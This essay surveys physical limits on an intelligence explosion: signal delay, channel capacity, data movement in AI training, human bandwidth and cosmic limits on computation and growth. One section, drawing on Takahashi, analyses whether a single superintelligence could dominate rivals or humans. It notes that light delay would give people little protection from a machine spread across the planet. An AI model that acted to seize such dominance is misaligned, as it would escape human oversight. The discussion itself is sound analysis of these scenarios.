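Keith Henson, an engineer who took part in early debates about planet-sized computers, worried that signal delay would divide societies as well as minds. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* (Henson, 2012), he argued that a mind cannot "be of one mind" if much of it doesn't know the current situation. He expected that people who had copied their minds into computers would compete to think faster, until the delay made even the Earth too large for conversation.

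Henson allowed two subjective seconds for a message and its reply, roughly what people tolerate on the telephone. At a millionfold speed-up, the participants could be no more than 300 metres apart. He imagined a sphere of that diameter deep in the ocean, with 28 million minds in a single layer on its surface, each in a computer the size of a coffee cup. Every further tenfold increase in speed would cut the population a hundredfold, so a community running at a hundred million times human speed would have only 2,800 members. These numbers also depend on cooling, because Henson used a single layer so that seawater could carry away the heat. If computers could fill the whole 300-metre sphere, it would hold 14 billion.

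A mind running a million times faster than a human one would wait, by its own clock, about a month for a reply from the Moon and about 63 years for one from the far side of the Earth's orbit. Henson put the latter wait at 2,169 years, which is far too high on his own assumptions, but a 63-year delay would still make it hard to govern anything at that distance.

Both men appealed to history. Cannell observed that for most of the past, people came up with new ideas locally much faster than they could spread them, so languages split and cultures diverged. Electronic communication has shortened delays enough to reverse this. He reckoned that minds a million times faster would face communication conditions like those before the telegraph, and minds a billion times faster would face conditions like those of prehistory. He thought global governments and markets would be unlikely or impossible at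 such speeds.

The historical evidence is mixed. Cannell compares the delays of a millionfold speed-up to those in the Roman Empire and the United States before the Civil War, both of which held large territories together for a long time. Henson mentioned the fall of Rome as a case where communications failed, but said he wasn't sure how such examples would apply. Sandberg is more precise, saying that an empire loses control of a province if its army takes longer to arrive than the rebels take to entrench themselves. Governors with the power to act locally can prevent this. If local decisions become faster and communications do not, the centre has to delegate more, and the provinces have more reason to break away.

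Signal delay already affects where financial firms put their machines. Henson quotes the technology speaker Kevin Slavin, who described trading firms moving into buildings near the point where the Internet enters New York. Firms on Wall Street were eight microseconds behind, the time a signal takes to travel about 1.7 kilometres through fibre. Even a delay this small matters because the fastest firm can take the profit. The example shows that the need for speed can draw machines to one place, but firms in different cities still trade with one another, so it does not show that distance ends cooperation.

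Several of Cannell's and Henson's readers objected that a machine need not mind a wait that would bore a human, because it could suspend itself, run more slowly or work on a thousand other projects until the answer came. This is a good reply to the claim that fast minds would lose interest in anything distant, but it doesn't help with decisions that can't wait, and the information is still out of date when it arrives. One commenter proposed avoiding the delay with quantum entanglement, which links the results of measurements on two separated particles. Others pointed out that measuring one particle doesn't change the odds of any result for the other, so entanglement can't carry a message.

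### Four ways to reduce or accept the delay

The most direct way to reduce signal delay is to make the machine smaller. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, summarises his suggestion that a very fast mind might cope with a slow outside world by being tiny, or by living in a virtual one. If designers make every part ten times smaller, signals cross the machine in a tenth of the time. But a component can't switch in less time than light takes to cross it, so smaller components can also run faster. If designers use that extra speed, a signal takes as many switching steps to cross the machine as before. A cube of a trillion trillion components has 100 million along each edge. If every component switches as fast as light allows, a signal takes at least 100 million steps to travel from one side to the other.

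Sandberg's third design is a ball of extremely dense nuclear matter with a radius of about 100 kilometres, much smaller than Zeus. But its parts are far more isolated from one another than those of Zeus, because nuclear reactions are so fast that a signal takes more than 10²⁰ switching times to cross the ball.

Heat also limits how small a fast mind can be, because dense processors need large radiators that force them apart. Robert Bradbury, the computer scientist who proposed nested shells of computers around a star, made this point in a December 1999 mailing-list message. He agreed that a larger brain thinks more slowly and that each increase in size brings less benefit than the last, but he thought the best design depended on the kind of problem.

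Another approach is to arrange the machine in levels. Small units work quickly on their own, groups of units exchange results less often, and the top level acts slowly on summaries from below. Sandberg's model is the human brain, in which fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems step in when needed. He says that people still experience themselves as one mind even after surgeons cut the main connection between the brain's two halves. He conjectures that a mind could have many more levels than the brain and tolerate much longer delays without losing its unity at the top.

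The brain is only one example, and its delays, measured in computing steps, are far shorter than a planet-sized machine's would be. One of Cannell's readers noted that on some theories consciousness is essentially serial. A mind could then have hardware on both the Earth and Jupiter's moons, but its consciousness could not be spread between them. If so, the top level of a very large machine might coordinate the levels below without sharing a single experience with them. It could still plan usefully, because plans that cover years don't need a response in milliseconds.

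Designers can also keep copies of knowledge wherever it is needed. Cannell suggested that a fast mind would copy most of the Internet into local storage instead of browsing it. This works well for mathematics or old books, which don't change, and less well for the state of a market or a war. Resch (2024) extended the idea to people in *Upload/Download*. In an email exchange with Henson about minds running in computers, he expected many copies of large populations, perhaps of all humanity, each in a compact cluster where everyone could talk without delay.

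Finally, a civilisation can have many minds instead of one, each working quickly on its own part of a problem and sending its conclusions to the others, as scientists did when letters took weeks. Another of Henson's readers, Tim Freeman, argued that growth doesn't require organisation. If communities keep producing offshoots, and those produce more, computers can fill the available space even if the result is "a bunch of squabbling fiefdoms".

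These replies succeed as far as total capability is concerned, because a collection of separate minds can use as much matter and energy as a single mind could. Even one compact mind could be extremely powerful. A kilogram of Lloyd's cold matter, far more than Kurzweil's 2045 forecast requires, would fit in a sphere about ten centimetres across. Heat would probably keep it from running at full speed, but light delay would not. Delay does limit how much knowledge and processing a single mind can use at once, so some serial problems would remain slow however many minds worked on them.

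Because a large machine keeps its total capability despite signal delay, the delay does little to refute reading (c), a very large but finite rise. It does count against reading (a), infinite growth, if each round of improvement needs at least one exchange across the machine, because each round then takes a minimum time. For an Earth-sized machine, that minimum is only 43 milliseconds, far too short to noticeably slow a finite explosion.

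### One dominant intelligence or many

If delay favours many minds over one, it may also affect who holds power. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi 2023, the English version of a 2018 Japanese paper) treats the speed of light as one of the constraints that determine which of two outcomes occurs. In one, a single superintelligence gains such a large lead that it can effectively counter anything its rivals could do. In the other, many AI systems depend on one another and none can dominate.

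An agent that wants to dominate has to predict its rivals' actions further ahead than the time they need to respond and the time messages take to travel. Adding distant computers gives it more processing power but delays its decisions, so any required response time limits how much computing it can use. Two agents with similar resources will have similar limits, and Takahashi argues that a slight advantage in prediction isn't enough. Many prediction problems become so much harder as they grow that an agent may need orders of magnitude more computing than its rivals to be sure of staying ahead.

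The agent could station copies of itself around the world so that one is always near where it needs to act. Takahashi replies that the copies would have to agree on what to do, and he cites two theorems about networks of computers. Under the CAP theorem, when a fault cuts some computers off from the rest, the system must either stop answering some requests or risk giving inconsistent answers. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may fail, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the others will reach agreement in a finite time. Takahashi accepts that real systems can usually get round both problems by waiting for a fault to clear, but an agent in a contest of speed may not be able to wait.

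He considers the speed of light a much stricter limit than heat, since reversible computing might avoid the Landauer limit and nobody knows how to send information faster than light. He doesn't claim that this limit rules out a single dominant intelligence. An agent might get ahead by repeatedly improving its own hardware instead of taking over distant computers. Or an agent that got ahead by luck could make its lead permanent before the others caught up.

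Takahashi doesn't calculate how large a lead would be enough, and the importance of delay depends on how fast the rivals are. A message sent through fibre to the other side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.19 seconds. That is close to the fastest human reaction time, about 0.15 seconds, and governments and companies take days or weeks to make decisions. A single machine spread around the planet could therefore exchange messages with all its parts before a human organisation responded, so light delay would give people very little protection from it. But a rival machine that thought a million times faster than a human would have more than two subjective days to act before the first machine received a reply from its far side.

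Copies with the same goals might not need to consult one another often. Soldiers under the same orders can act together without a radio, and identical copies could predict one another much better than soldiers can. Delay stops the copies from sharing up-to-date knowledge, but they could still start with the same aims and act as one dominant power for as long as those aims stayed the same. However, each copy would learn from different events and might gradually change.

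## Channel capacity and the movement of information

Copies of a mind that learn different things can stay alike only by exchanging what they have learned. Signal delay determines when the first bit of a message arrives, and the link's channel capacity is the maximum number of bits that can follow each second. Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, showed in 1948 that every noisy link has such a maximum.

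A finite channel capacity limits how fast information moves, but not how much accumulates over time or how many new conclusions a machine can compute from data it already holds.

### Shannon's theorem

Suppose a link uses a range of frequencies *B* hertz wide. The sender can transmit 2*B* independent values per second, and if the receiver can tell *M* levels apart, each value carries log₂ *M* bits. Noise blurs the levels together. A signal of power *S* mixed with noise of power *N* has roughly √(1 + *S*/*N*) distinguishable levels, where the square root appears because power is proportional to the square of the signal's height. The capacity in bits per second is therefore

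*C* = 2*B* log₂ √(1 + *S*/*N*) = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*).

Counting levels only makes the formula plausible. Shannon proved that at any rate below *C*, a suitable code can make errors as rare as the user likes, and that no code can do this above *C*. The code spreads each part of the message over many transmitted values, so the receiver can still recover the message when noise corrupts a few of them.

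A link with a bandwidth of 1 terahertz and a signal with 1,000 times the power of the noise has a capacity of about 10¹³ bits per second. The receiver can distinguish about 32 levels, which is 5 bits per value, and two trillion values arrive each second. Doubling the capacity by power alone requires 10 bits per value, or about 1,000 levels. The signal then needs about a million times the power of the noise, which is 1,000 times the original signal power. Adding a second identical link would also double the rate, with only twice the power.

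The table shows how quickly extra power stops helping. It assumes that the only noise is thermal noise at 300 kelvin, which has a power of *kT* per hertz of bandwidth. The last column compares the energy per bit with the lowest value that thermal noise allows.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Capacity at 1 THz (bits per second) | Power received | Energy per bit, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
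| 1 | 10¹² | 4 nanowatts | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 10¹³ | 4 microwatts | 145 |
| 1 million | 2 × 10¹³ | 4 milliwatts | 72,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 × 10¹³ | 4 watts | 48 million |

### Energy and quantum limits

Shannon's formula, *C* = *B* log₂(1 + *P*/*N*), sets a minimum energy for each bit received. With a fixed signal power *P*, a wider band *B* lets in more noise, *N* = *kTB*, so the signal-to-noise ratio *P*/*N* falls. When the ratio is small, log₂(1 + *P*/*N*) is close to *P*/(*N* ln 2), and *B* cancels out. As the band widens, the capacity approaches *P*/(*kT* ln 2) but never exceeds it. Each bit therefore needs at least *kT* ln 2 of received energy, the same as the Landauer limit. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) concludes that high signal-to-noise ratios waste energy.

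Erasing a bit turns this energy into heat, but receiving one does not have to. Sandberg points out that the signal must contain the energy, but that a well-designed machine could recover part of it afterwards.

Cooling the receiver reduces thermal noise, but quantum mechanics limits the transmission rate even without noise, because light comes in photons and a fixed power supplies only so many of them. Lachmann, Newman and Moore, in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, calculated the highest possible rate by imagining a long tube with mirrored walls, full of light, in which each possible arrangement of photons stands for a different message. The sender opens one end and lets the light out towards the receiver. Finding the most information a given energy can carry is mathematically the same problem as finding the most disordered light with that energy. Physicists already knew that this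 is the light a warm object gives off. An ideally efficient transmission therefore looks just like heat radiation to anyone who doesn't know the code.

For a transmitter and receiver of one square metre each, one metre apart, the limit at one watt is 1.61 × 10²¹ bits per second, and it rises as *P*^(3/4). Reaching it would require the receiver to record the exact direction or position of every photon. If the receiver records only the photons' energy, timing and polarisation, the limit is

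*C* = √(4π²*P*/3*h*) / ln 2,

or 2.03 × 10¹⁷ bits per second at one watt. The British physicist John Pendry had derived a limit of this form in 1983. Neither the distance nor the size of the antennas affects it. Because it rises only with the square root of the power, doubling the rate takes four times the power.

The larger figure cannot be achieved at room temperature. The ideal one-watt signal has the spectrum of an object at about 86 kelvin, and thermal radiation from a room-temperature receiver would overwhelm it. With thermal noise at 300 kelvin, one watt can deliver at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second.

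These limits are far above the speeds of present links. Sandberg cites Nielsen's law, the observation that users' Internet speeds rise by about 50 per cent a year, and calculates that this trend would reach the physical limit before the end of this century. Starting from a gigabit per second, it would reach the single-beam limit at one watt in 47 years and the higher limit in 69. Endless exponential growth, reading (b), is therefore impossible for any single link, as it is for the computing speed of a kilogram of matter. Further growth would require more links.

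### Why a larger machine has less bandwidth for each part

Links take up space, so only a limited number can pass through each square metre of a machine's surface. If the machine grows to a thousand times its volume, it can hold a thousand times as many parts, but its surface area grows only a hundredfold. If the number of links per square metre stays the same, each part has a tenth of its former share of the connections to the outside. The same limit applies inside the machine, because every signal between its two halves has to cross the plane that divides them, and the area of that plane also grows only a hundredfold.

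In Sandberg's Zeus design, the diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, connecting every node to every other would take a number of links proportional to the sixth power of the radius. Sandberg instead gives each node about 100 links. One link in a hundred goes to a distant part of the sphere, and the rest go to neighbours. This makes a small-world network, in which a short chain of intermediate nodes connects any two.

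Even one long link per node is enough to fill the machine. A node is a cube 0.3 millimetres across, with a volume of 0.027 cubic millimetres. The average long link is 12,000 kilometres long and a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide, so its volume is 120 cubic millimetres. Two nodes share each link, so each node accounts for 60 cubic millimetres of link, over 2,200 times its own volume. Links therefore fill more than 99.9 per cent of Zeus. All the computing and memory fits into a layer 1.35 kilometres thick at the surface, and the interior contains only connections.

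Long links take up a greater share of the volume in a larger system. The number of nodes grows with the cube of the radius, but the links also get longer, so their total volume grows with the fourth power. By Sandberg's figures, nodes and long links would take up equal space in a sphere with a radius of about four kilometres.

Energy is a second constraint. Zeus runs at 4 kelvin, so it can radiate only about 10 gigawatts. Sandberg divided this power among the links of 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, but only about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes of the size he gives would fit into the layer. With that number, each link could carry about 100 bits per second if the machine lost all the energy in its signals. Sandberg expects it to recover most of that energy, which would raise the rate by a few orders of magnitude.

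A machine's geometry and energy supply limit how much information each part can receive about what the other parts are doing, so larger machines must do more of their work locally.

### Training AI systems on many chips

Chip designers already face the same problem. An H100, an AI accelerator made by Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ multiplications of 8-bit numbers per second, each followed by an addition. Its memory supplies only 3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second. To run at full speed, the chip has to use each byte from memory about 300 times.

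It can do so because AI systems spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows each takes *n*³ multiplications but moves only 3*n*² numbers, counting the result. Each number therefore takes part in *n*/3 multiplications on average, and an *n* of about 900 keeps an H100 fully occupied. If a thousand chips share the job, each does a thousandth of the multiplications but needs a hundredth of the data, so it moves ten times as much data per multiplication. The data each chip needs shrinks more slowly than its share of the work, just as a sphere's surface area shrinks more slowly than its volume.

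In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a training run could become before moving data slowed it down. They assumed a three-month run using technology close to that of 2024. Above about 10²⁸ floating-point operations in total, about a hundred times the largest run at the time, chips would be idle for a growing share of the run because data would not reach them fast enough. Specialised high-bandwidth connections between chips could raise this threshold to about 10³⁰, but about 10³¹ would be an absolute limit.

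Up to that limit, adding chips still helps, but by less and less. In one case, the share of time that chips spend on useful work falls in proportion to the cube root of their number, so a thousand times as many chips do a hundred times as much work. Near 10³¹ operations, latency is the obstacle, and extra chips don't help.

The latency limit exists because some training steps must happen in order. Each layer of a model needs the output of the layer before it. The model also trains on data in batches, and the update from one batch must finish before the next batch starts. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 blocks of layers, four consecutive matrix multiplications per block, and at least 9 microseconds per multiplication, including communication. Each batch then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, however many chips there are, so about two billion batches fit into three months. At four million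 tokens (words or pieces of words) per batch, that is enough data for a run of roughly 2 × 10³¹ operations.

The most important feature of this limit for an intelligence explosion is that the largest possible training run is proportional to the square of its duration, because a longer run can process more data and a larger model needs more data. A six-month run could be four times as large as a three-month run. If the limit for three months is 10³¹ operations, then on the same assumptions a one-day run could reach only about 10²⁷, and a one-hour run about 2 × 10²⁴, a fiftieth of the largest run in 2024. Developers who want a shorter generation time would have to accept smaller training runs.

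These figures are estimates, not physical limits, and could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100 because they depend on the square of several uncertain quantities. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better connections could raise the limit at most a hundredfold, and that going further would require new training methods. Larger batches would help, but beyond a certain size, adding more data to a batch improves the model little. Researchers disagree about how fast that size grows as models improve. Wider models with fewer layers would also help, if they learned as well as deep ones. Under more optimistic but speculative assumptions, the threshold at which chips start to wait rises about a thousandfold.

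Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to reach 10²⁸ operations about three years after their paper, if the largest runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs in October 2026 would be about 16 times the 2024 record, still several times smaller than the size at which data movement begins to limit training. Their analysis is therefore still a forecast, and new hardware or training methods could change it before anyone can test it.

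### Sending less

Besides adding links, engineers can reduce the number of bits that have to travel. Compression removes whatever the receiver could have predicted. A computer file typically stores English text at 8 bits per character, but Shannon estimated that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, because the preceding text makes most letters easy to guess. Perfect compression would therefore shrink the file to about an eighth of its size, and any further reduction would lose content.

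The more a sender and receiver have in common, the less the sender needs to transmit. People can convey a lot in a short sentence because they share a language, a history and a situation. Two copies of the same AI model would share far more and could send each other only what was new. But a copy can't predict the other's discoveries and measurements, so compression helps least with them.

Another option is to process data where it arises and send only the results. In the eye, for example, light-sensitive cone cells produce about 1.6 billion bits per second, but the optic nerve carries 100 million or fewer to the brain. The drawback is that the receiver can't recover the data the sender discarded.

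A machine can also transmit its entire trained model at once. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 8 × 10¹² bits at one byte per parameter. The terahertz link could transmit it in less than a second, and the copy could then work without further contact. Data could also be delivered physically. Sandberg's 1999 paper mentions an estimate that molecular memory could hold about 5 × 10²¹ bits per cubic centimetre. Delivering a cubic centimetre of this memory each day would average 6 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, nearly a third of the single-beam quantum limit at one watt, though every bit would arrive up to a day late.

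### People and machines

In many scenarios, the narrowest link is the one between a machine and a person. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second. They counted how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. A skilled typist produces 120 words per minute, which is 10 bits per second at five characters per word and one bit per character.

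Tasks that separate perception from movement give similar figures, which suggests that slow fingers are not to blame. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took in the arrangement, about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. A memory champion learned the order of a pack of cards at about 18 bits per second. Zheng and Meister's full list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so the figure of 10 is right only to within a factor of about five. That error is small compared with the gap between these rates and the roughly one billion bits per second that the senses take in.

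At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a person would express about 17 billion bits in 80 years, or roughly two gigabytes. The terahertz link could carry that in two milliseconds. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* gives an upper bound on the brain's storage, based on about 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between nerve cells) holding around 5 bits each. Filling that capacity at 10 bits per second would take over a million years.

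Zheng and Meister address the objection that the brain absorbs much more than people can report. They cite an experiment in which raising kittens among vertical stripes changed the wiring of their visual system. They calculate that a complete adjustment to the narrower range of angles would amount to only about two bits. A visible change in the brain can therefore reflect very little information, but the calculation covers only one property of what the kittens saw, so it is weak evidence of how much animals learn without awareness in general.

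Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits per second is a problem for Kurzweil's forecast that a direct connection to AI will enhance human intelligence a millionfold, and for Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, which aims to increase the bandwidth between humans and machines. *Thinking Slowly*, from their university, Caltech, takes the result to mean that an implant wouldn't help much, since the brain would still communicate through it at the same rate.

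Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, expects adding electrodes to a brain implant to bring real gains at first and strongly diminishing returns later. An implant with more electrodes can speed up communication by bypassing damaged nerves, reducing errors and predicting what the user wants to say. But it also picks up words that the user considered and rejected, so the user still has to choose and confirm the right ones. As evidence that the brain's pace is hard to change, Jiang notes that mammals' brains differ in volume by a factor of several thousand but have rhythms of much the same frequency. One proposed explanation is that the brain has to keep time with muscles, which work in a similar way in all mammals.

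He also accepts that the 10-bit figure comes from people using ordinary bodies, and that thoughts might flow faster inside the brain than anyone can express them. Nobody has measured that flow. Learning through an implant may be no easier. A pianist's skill, for example, depends on hand size and years of corrected mistakes, so copying one pianist's brain activity into another person wouldn't transfer the skill.

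A defender of Kurzweil could reply that the added hardware would do most of the thinking and needn't send its work through the slow part, so the combined system could be a million times more capable than a person. But the biological brain would contribute very little, and it is debatable whether that would be enhancing a human or building a machine with a human attached.

The human bottleneck is consistent with reading (c), in which machines far surpass humans before growth levels off. If anything, the bottleneck makes a technological singularity more likely, since people who take in a few dozen bits per second will lose track of fast-moving technology sooner. It could slow an intelligence explosion only if people insist on checking each step. Even at 45 bits per second, the fastest reading rate on Zheng and Meister's list, a person needs about three hours to read 100,000 words.

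### A mind and the world

A machine that thinks very fast also has to wait for observations. Sandberg (2018) explains that light and sound deliver energy at a limited rate, so a sensor that takes more samples per second collects less energy in each. If a million photons per second reach one point of a camera, about a thousand arrive in a millisecond, and random variation makes the measured brightness uncertain by about 3 per cent. In a microsecond, which would feel like a second to a mind running a million times faster than a human, about one photon arrives, and the sensor can barely tell light from dark. Brighter lighting and larger lenses help, but an observer can't increase the light that a faint star emits.

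Acting on the world is slow too, because large objects take time to move. If a robot arm needs a tenth of a second to respond, the same mind waits more than a day of its own time. Sandberg concludes that fast computing is most useful for small systems with strong signals, and less useful for large ones that depend on weak and uncertain data.

With a fixed set of sensors and links, the total amount of data received grows linearly. It can't become infinite by a finite date, as reading (a) would require, and it can't keep growing exponentially unless the number or speed of the links does too. But the links set no upper limit on the total. A single terahertz link would deliver about 3 × 10²⁰ bits every year for as long as the machine had room to store them.

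Much useful knowledge also requires no new data. The rules of chess fit on a page, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. By Shannon's measure, working out those moves adds no information, because the rules already imply them. But a player who has worked them out can win games that a player who knows only the rules would lose. Kurzweil's equations describe knowledge of how to design computers, some of which can also be worked out from what is already known. A machine could find a better algorithm or circuit layout by calculation, without receiving any new data. But if existing theory and data don't determine how a new material behaves, someone has to run an experiment and wait for the result.

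## Growth into space, and proposals for escaping a finite universe

A civilisation whose machines have reached their physical limits can still build more of them. If computing speed doubled every year, a kilogram of matter would reach Lloyd's limit within about 120 years, and further growth would need more matter. Most matter is outside the solar system, and nobody can reach it faster than light.

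### The cubic limit

Suppose that a civilisation expands in all directions at the speed of light, *c*. After *t* years it fills a sphere of radius *ct*. If matter has the same density ρ everywhere, the civilisation has reached a mass of

*M* = (4π/3) ρ*c*³*t*³.

Dividing the yearly increase by the amount already reached gives the growth rate:

(d*M*/d*t*)/*M* = 3/*t*.

The density and the speed cancel out, so the rate depends only on how long the expansion has lasted. The table compares this growth with an economy growing at a steady 2 per cent a year, counting both from year 10.

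| Year of expansion | Growth rate of resources | Years until they next double | Resources since year 10 | 2% economy since year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 2.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 | 2% | 39 | 3,400 | 16 |
| 300 | 1% | 78 | 27,000 | 310 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 780 | 27 million | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 7,800 | 27 billion | 10²⁵⁸ |

At first, resources grow faster than the economy. The economy overtakes them in about year 640, and after that the gap widens without limit. Computing that doubles every year needs a continuous growth rate of 69 per cent, which expansion alone can sustain for only 4.3 years, about as long as light takes to reach the nearest star.

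*What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) uses the same *t*³ law to argue that long-term economic growth cannot stay exponential. It adds that matter is unevenly distributed. Reaching the far end of the Milky Way takes at least 60,000 years. Beyond it are its small satellite galaxies, then a gap of about a million light-years before Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. A civilisation crossing that gap would find almost no new matter for a million years.

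A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, proposed a stricter limit. If the civilisation immediately uses up everything it reaches, only the surface of the sphere is productive. Output then grows as *t*², and the growth rate is 2/*t*.

Using all the matter in the galaxy would prolong exponential growth in computing surprisingly little. By Sandberg and Manheim's figures, the galaxy contains about 2 × 10⁴¹ kilograms of ordinary matter, enough for 137 doublings from a single kilogram. Improving hardware from a present-day AI accelerator to Lloyd's ultimate laptop would provide another 119, for a total of 256. At one doubling a year, a civilisation that started with one kilogram of chips would need the entire galaxy after 256 years, but even at light speed it could have expanded only 256 light-years from home.

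### Ten thousand years of ordinary growth

Even modest growth reaches this limit if it lasts long enough. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, considered a world economy that grows by 2 per cent a year, doubling about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

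In *Limits to growth*, Hanson (2009) had already called ten thousand more years of growth at current rates physically impossible. With a doubling time of 15 years, that would be growth by a factor of 10²⁰⁰, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living.

Growth would reach the limits of energy supply earlier. Magnus Vinding's essay in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) reports a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed that energy use grows by 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold each century. To meet that demand, solar panels would have to cover all the Earth's land in under 350 years and the oceans as well in 400. Civilisation would need the Sun's whole output after 1,350 years and that of every star in the galaxy after 2,500. Nuclear fusion on Earth wouldn't help, because any source that kept up with demand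 for 1,400 years would have to produce more power than the Sun.

Vinding concludes that growth rates must fall to nearly zero very soon on a cosmic timescale, and he thinks the peak may already have passed. World growth was around 6 per cent a year in the mid-1960s and about 3.5 per cent when he wrote. Physics supports the first conclusion but not the second, because the physical limits are so distant that growth could speed up before reaching them.

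Hanson expects economic growth to speed up. Extrapolating from earlier transitions, such as the one from farming to industry, he predicted that within about 70 years the world economy could start doubling every 7 to 16 days. At one doubling every 15 days, the economy would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in about 27 years, so growth at that pace would have to stop within decades.

Karnofsky similarly argues that growth of a few per cent a year is a brief and unusual phase, which could end in stagnation, collapse or an explosion. Yearly doubling would reach the limit on atoms within about 250 years, and monthly doubling within 20. So the argument that growth must end doesn't count against reading (c), in which growth carries machines far beyond humans before it levels off.

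### Whether value can keep rising without more atoms

Economic output is a measure of value, not of matter, and people may keep finding better ways to arrange the same atoms. In a 2009 reply to Hanson on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan imagined a universe that contains one person and one very good virtual-reality machine, inside which that person is a god. The example suggests that living standards could rise enormously without more material.

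Hanson doubted that virtual experiences could be good enough to provide the required factor. A reader who plays video games agreed from experience, saying that doubling the number of planets in a game soon stops making it more fun, and that extra detail would matter less once the game became hard to distinguish from real life.

Karnofsky tested the idea with numbers in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He supposed that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person enjoying a year of such seconds. An economy growing by 2 per cent a year would reach that total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each person's year would have to be about 20 billion times better.

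Karnofsky also asked what it would mean for a single experience to be worth 10⁷¹ times the world's annual output. Someone who valued it that highly and didn't mind risk would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10⁷¹ chance of having it. If the galaxy had one person for every atom and they all took the gamble, probably nobody would win. He claims that a trend a couple of centuries old is a poor reason to expect such an experience, though he doesn't claim to have proved it impossible.

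Sandberg and Manheim made very generous assumptions about how much people could produce. In one case, the whole mass of the Milky Way instantly becomes 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, who each produce a million dollars' worth of value a year for 100,000 years. That is an annual return of 0.08 per cent on everything humanity could invest today. If each person produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year, the return would still be only 0.3 per cent.

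Sandberg and Manheim also derive an upper limit on value. People show what they value by choosing between states of the world, and a finite region has finitely many distinguishable states, so the best can be only a finite number of steps above the worst. If value is a number, some physical system has to store it. They allow the Milky Way 10¹³⁴ bits, enough for a number with 3 × 10¹³³ digits. The Bekenstein bound gives a much lower limit for the galaxy's mass, roughly 10¹⁰⁷ bits. Even under that limit, value growing at 2 per cent a year would take about 10¹⁰⁸ years to reach the largest number the galaxy could store.

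Reading (b), endless exponential growth, is therefore false in principle for value, but this ceiling is too high to matter. Karnofsky's case against reading (b) is stronger, and it depends on a judgement about what anyone could come to value. Computing is different because matter and energy limit its growth within centuries.

### How much the universe can compute

Lloyd has estimated how much computing all the matter in the universe could have done so far. As Lloyd explains in *Computational capacity of the universe*, light has had time to reach an observer from a volume of roughly *c*³*t*³, where *t* is now the age of the universe. The matter in that volume has an energy of about ρ*c*² × *c*³*t*³. Dividing by ħ gives the most operations per second, from the Margolus-Levitin bound, and multiplying by *t* gives the total:

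operations ≈ ρ*c*⁵*t*⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰.

Lloyd ignored factors of 2 and π, so the result is accurate only to within about a factor of ten. If all the matter became radiation, it could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. Gravity might raise that to 10¹²⁰, but physicists would need a quantum theory of gravity to confirm it. Lloyd estimated that all the computers ever built had performed at most about 10³¹ operations by the early 2000s.

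Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) calculates a similar limit for the future. It considers a civilisation that sends self-copying machines outwards at nearly the speed of light to turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how much energy comes back. Beyond a distance called the horizon, space carries everything away faster than light can return. Matter is worth converting only within half that distance, which is an eighth of the volume, because radiation from further away would never arrive. The expansion also stretches the returning radiation, so on average only an eighth of its energy gets home. The civilisation can therefore collect 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

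The acceleration also sets a minimum temperature. The horizon gives off faint radiation at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and keeping a computer colder than that takes a constant supply of energy. At this temperature the Landauer limit is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules per bit. Dividing the energy by this figure gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, the most the civilisation can ever process at home. If the distant machines did the computing and sent back only results, the total would be about a sixth as large, because each machine would eventually lose contact with home.

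Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. They don't show the calculation, but their limit on total computation, 10¹²⁰, is about 2⁴⁰⁰, and 400 doublings at 18 months each take 600 years. A limit on the total also limits the rate, because under exponential growth about half of all computation so far happens in the latest doubling period.

The count of 400 doublings starts from a single bit. Starting from Lloyd's 10³¹ operations leaves about 296 doublings, or 440 years. According to Vinding, Krauss later lowered his figure to less than 400 years, partly because computing power had already been doubling for over a century.

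A civilisation that used reversible computing could carry out more steps than the cap allows, because reversible steps aren't bound by the Landauer limit. But the same energy can hold only about 10¹²⁰ bits, so the civilisation couldn't keep producing new results for ever.

### Endless thought on finite energy

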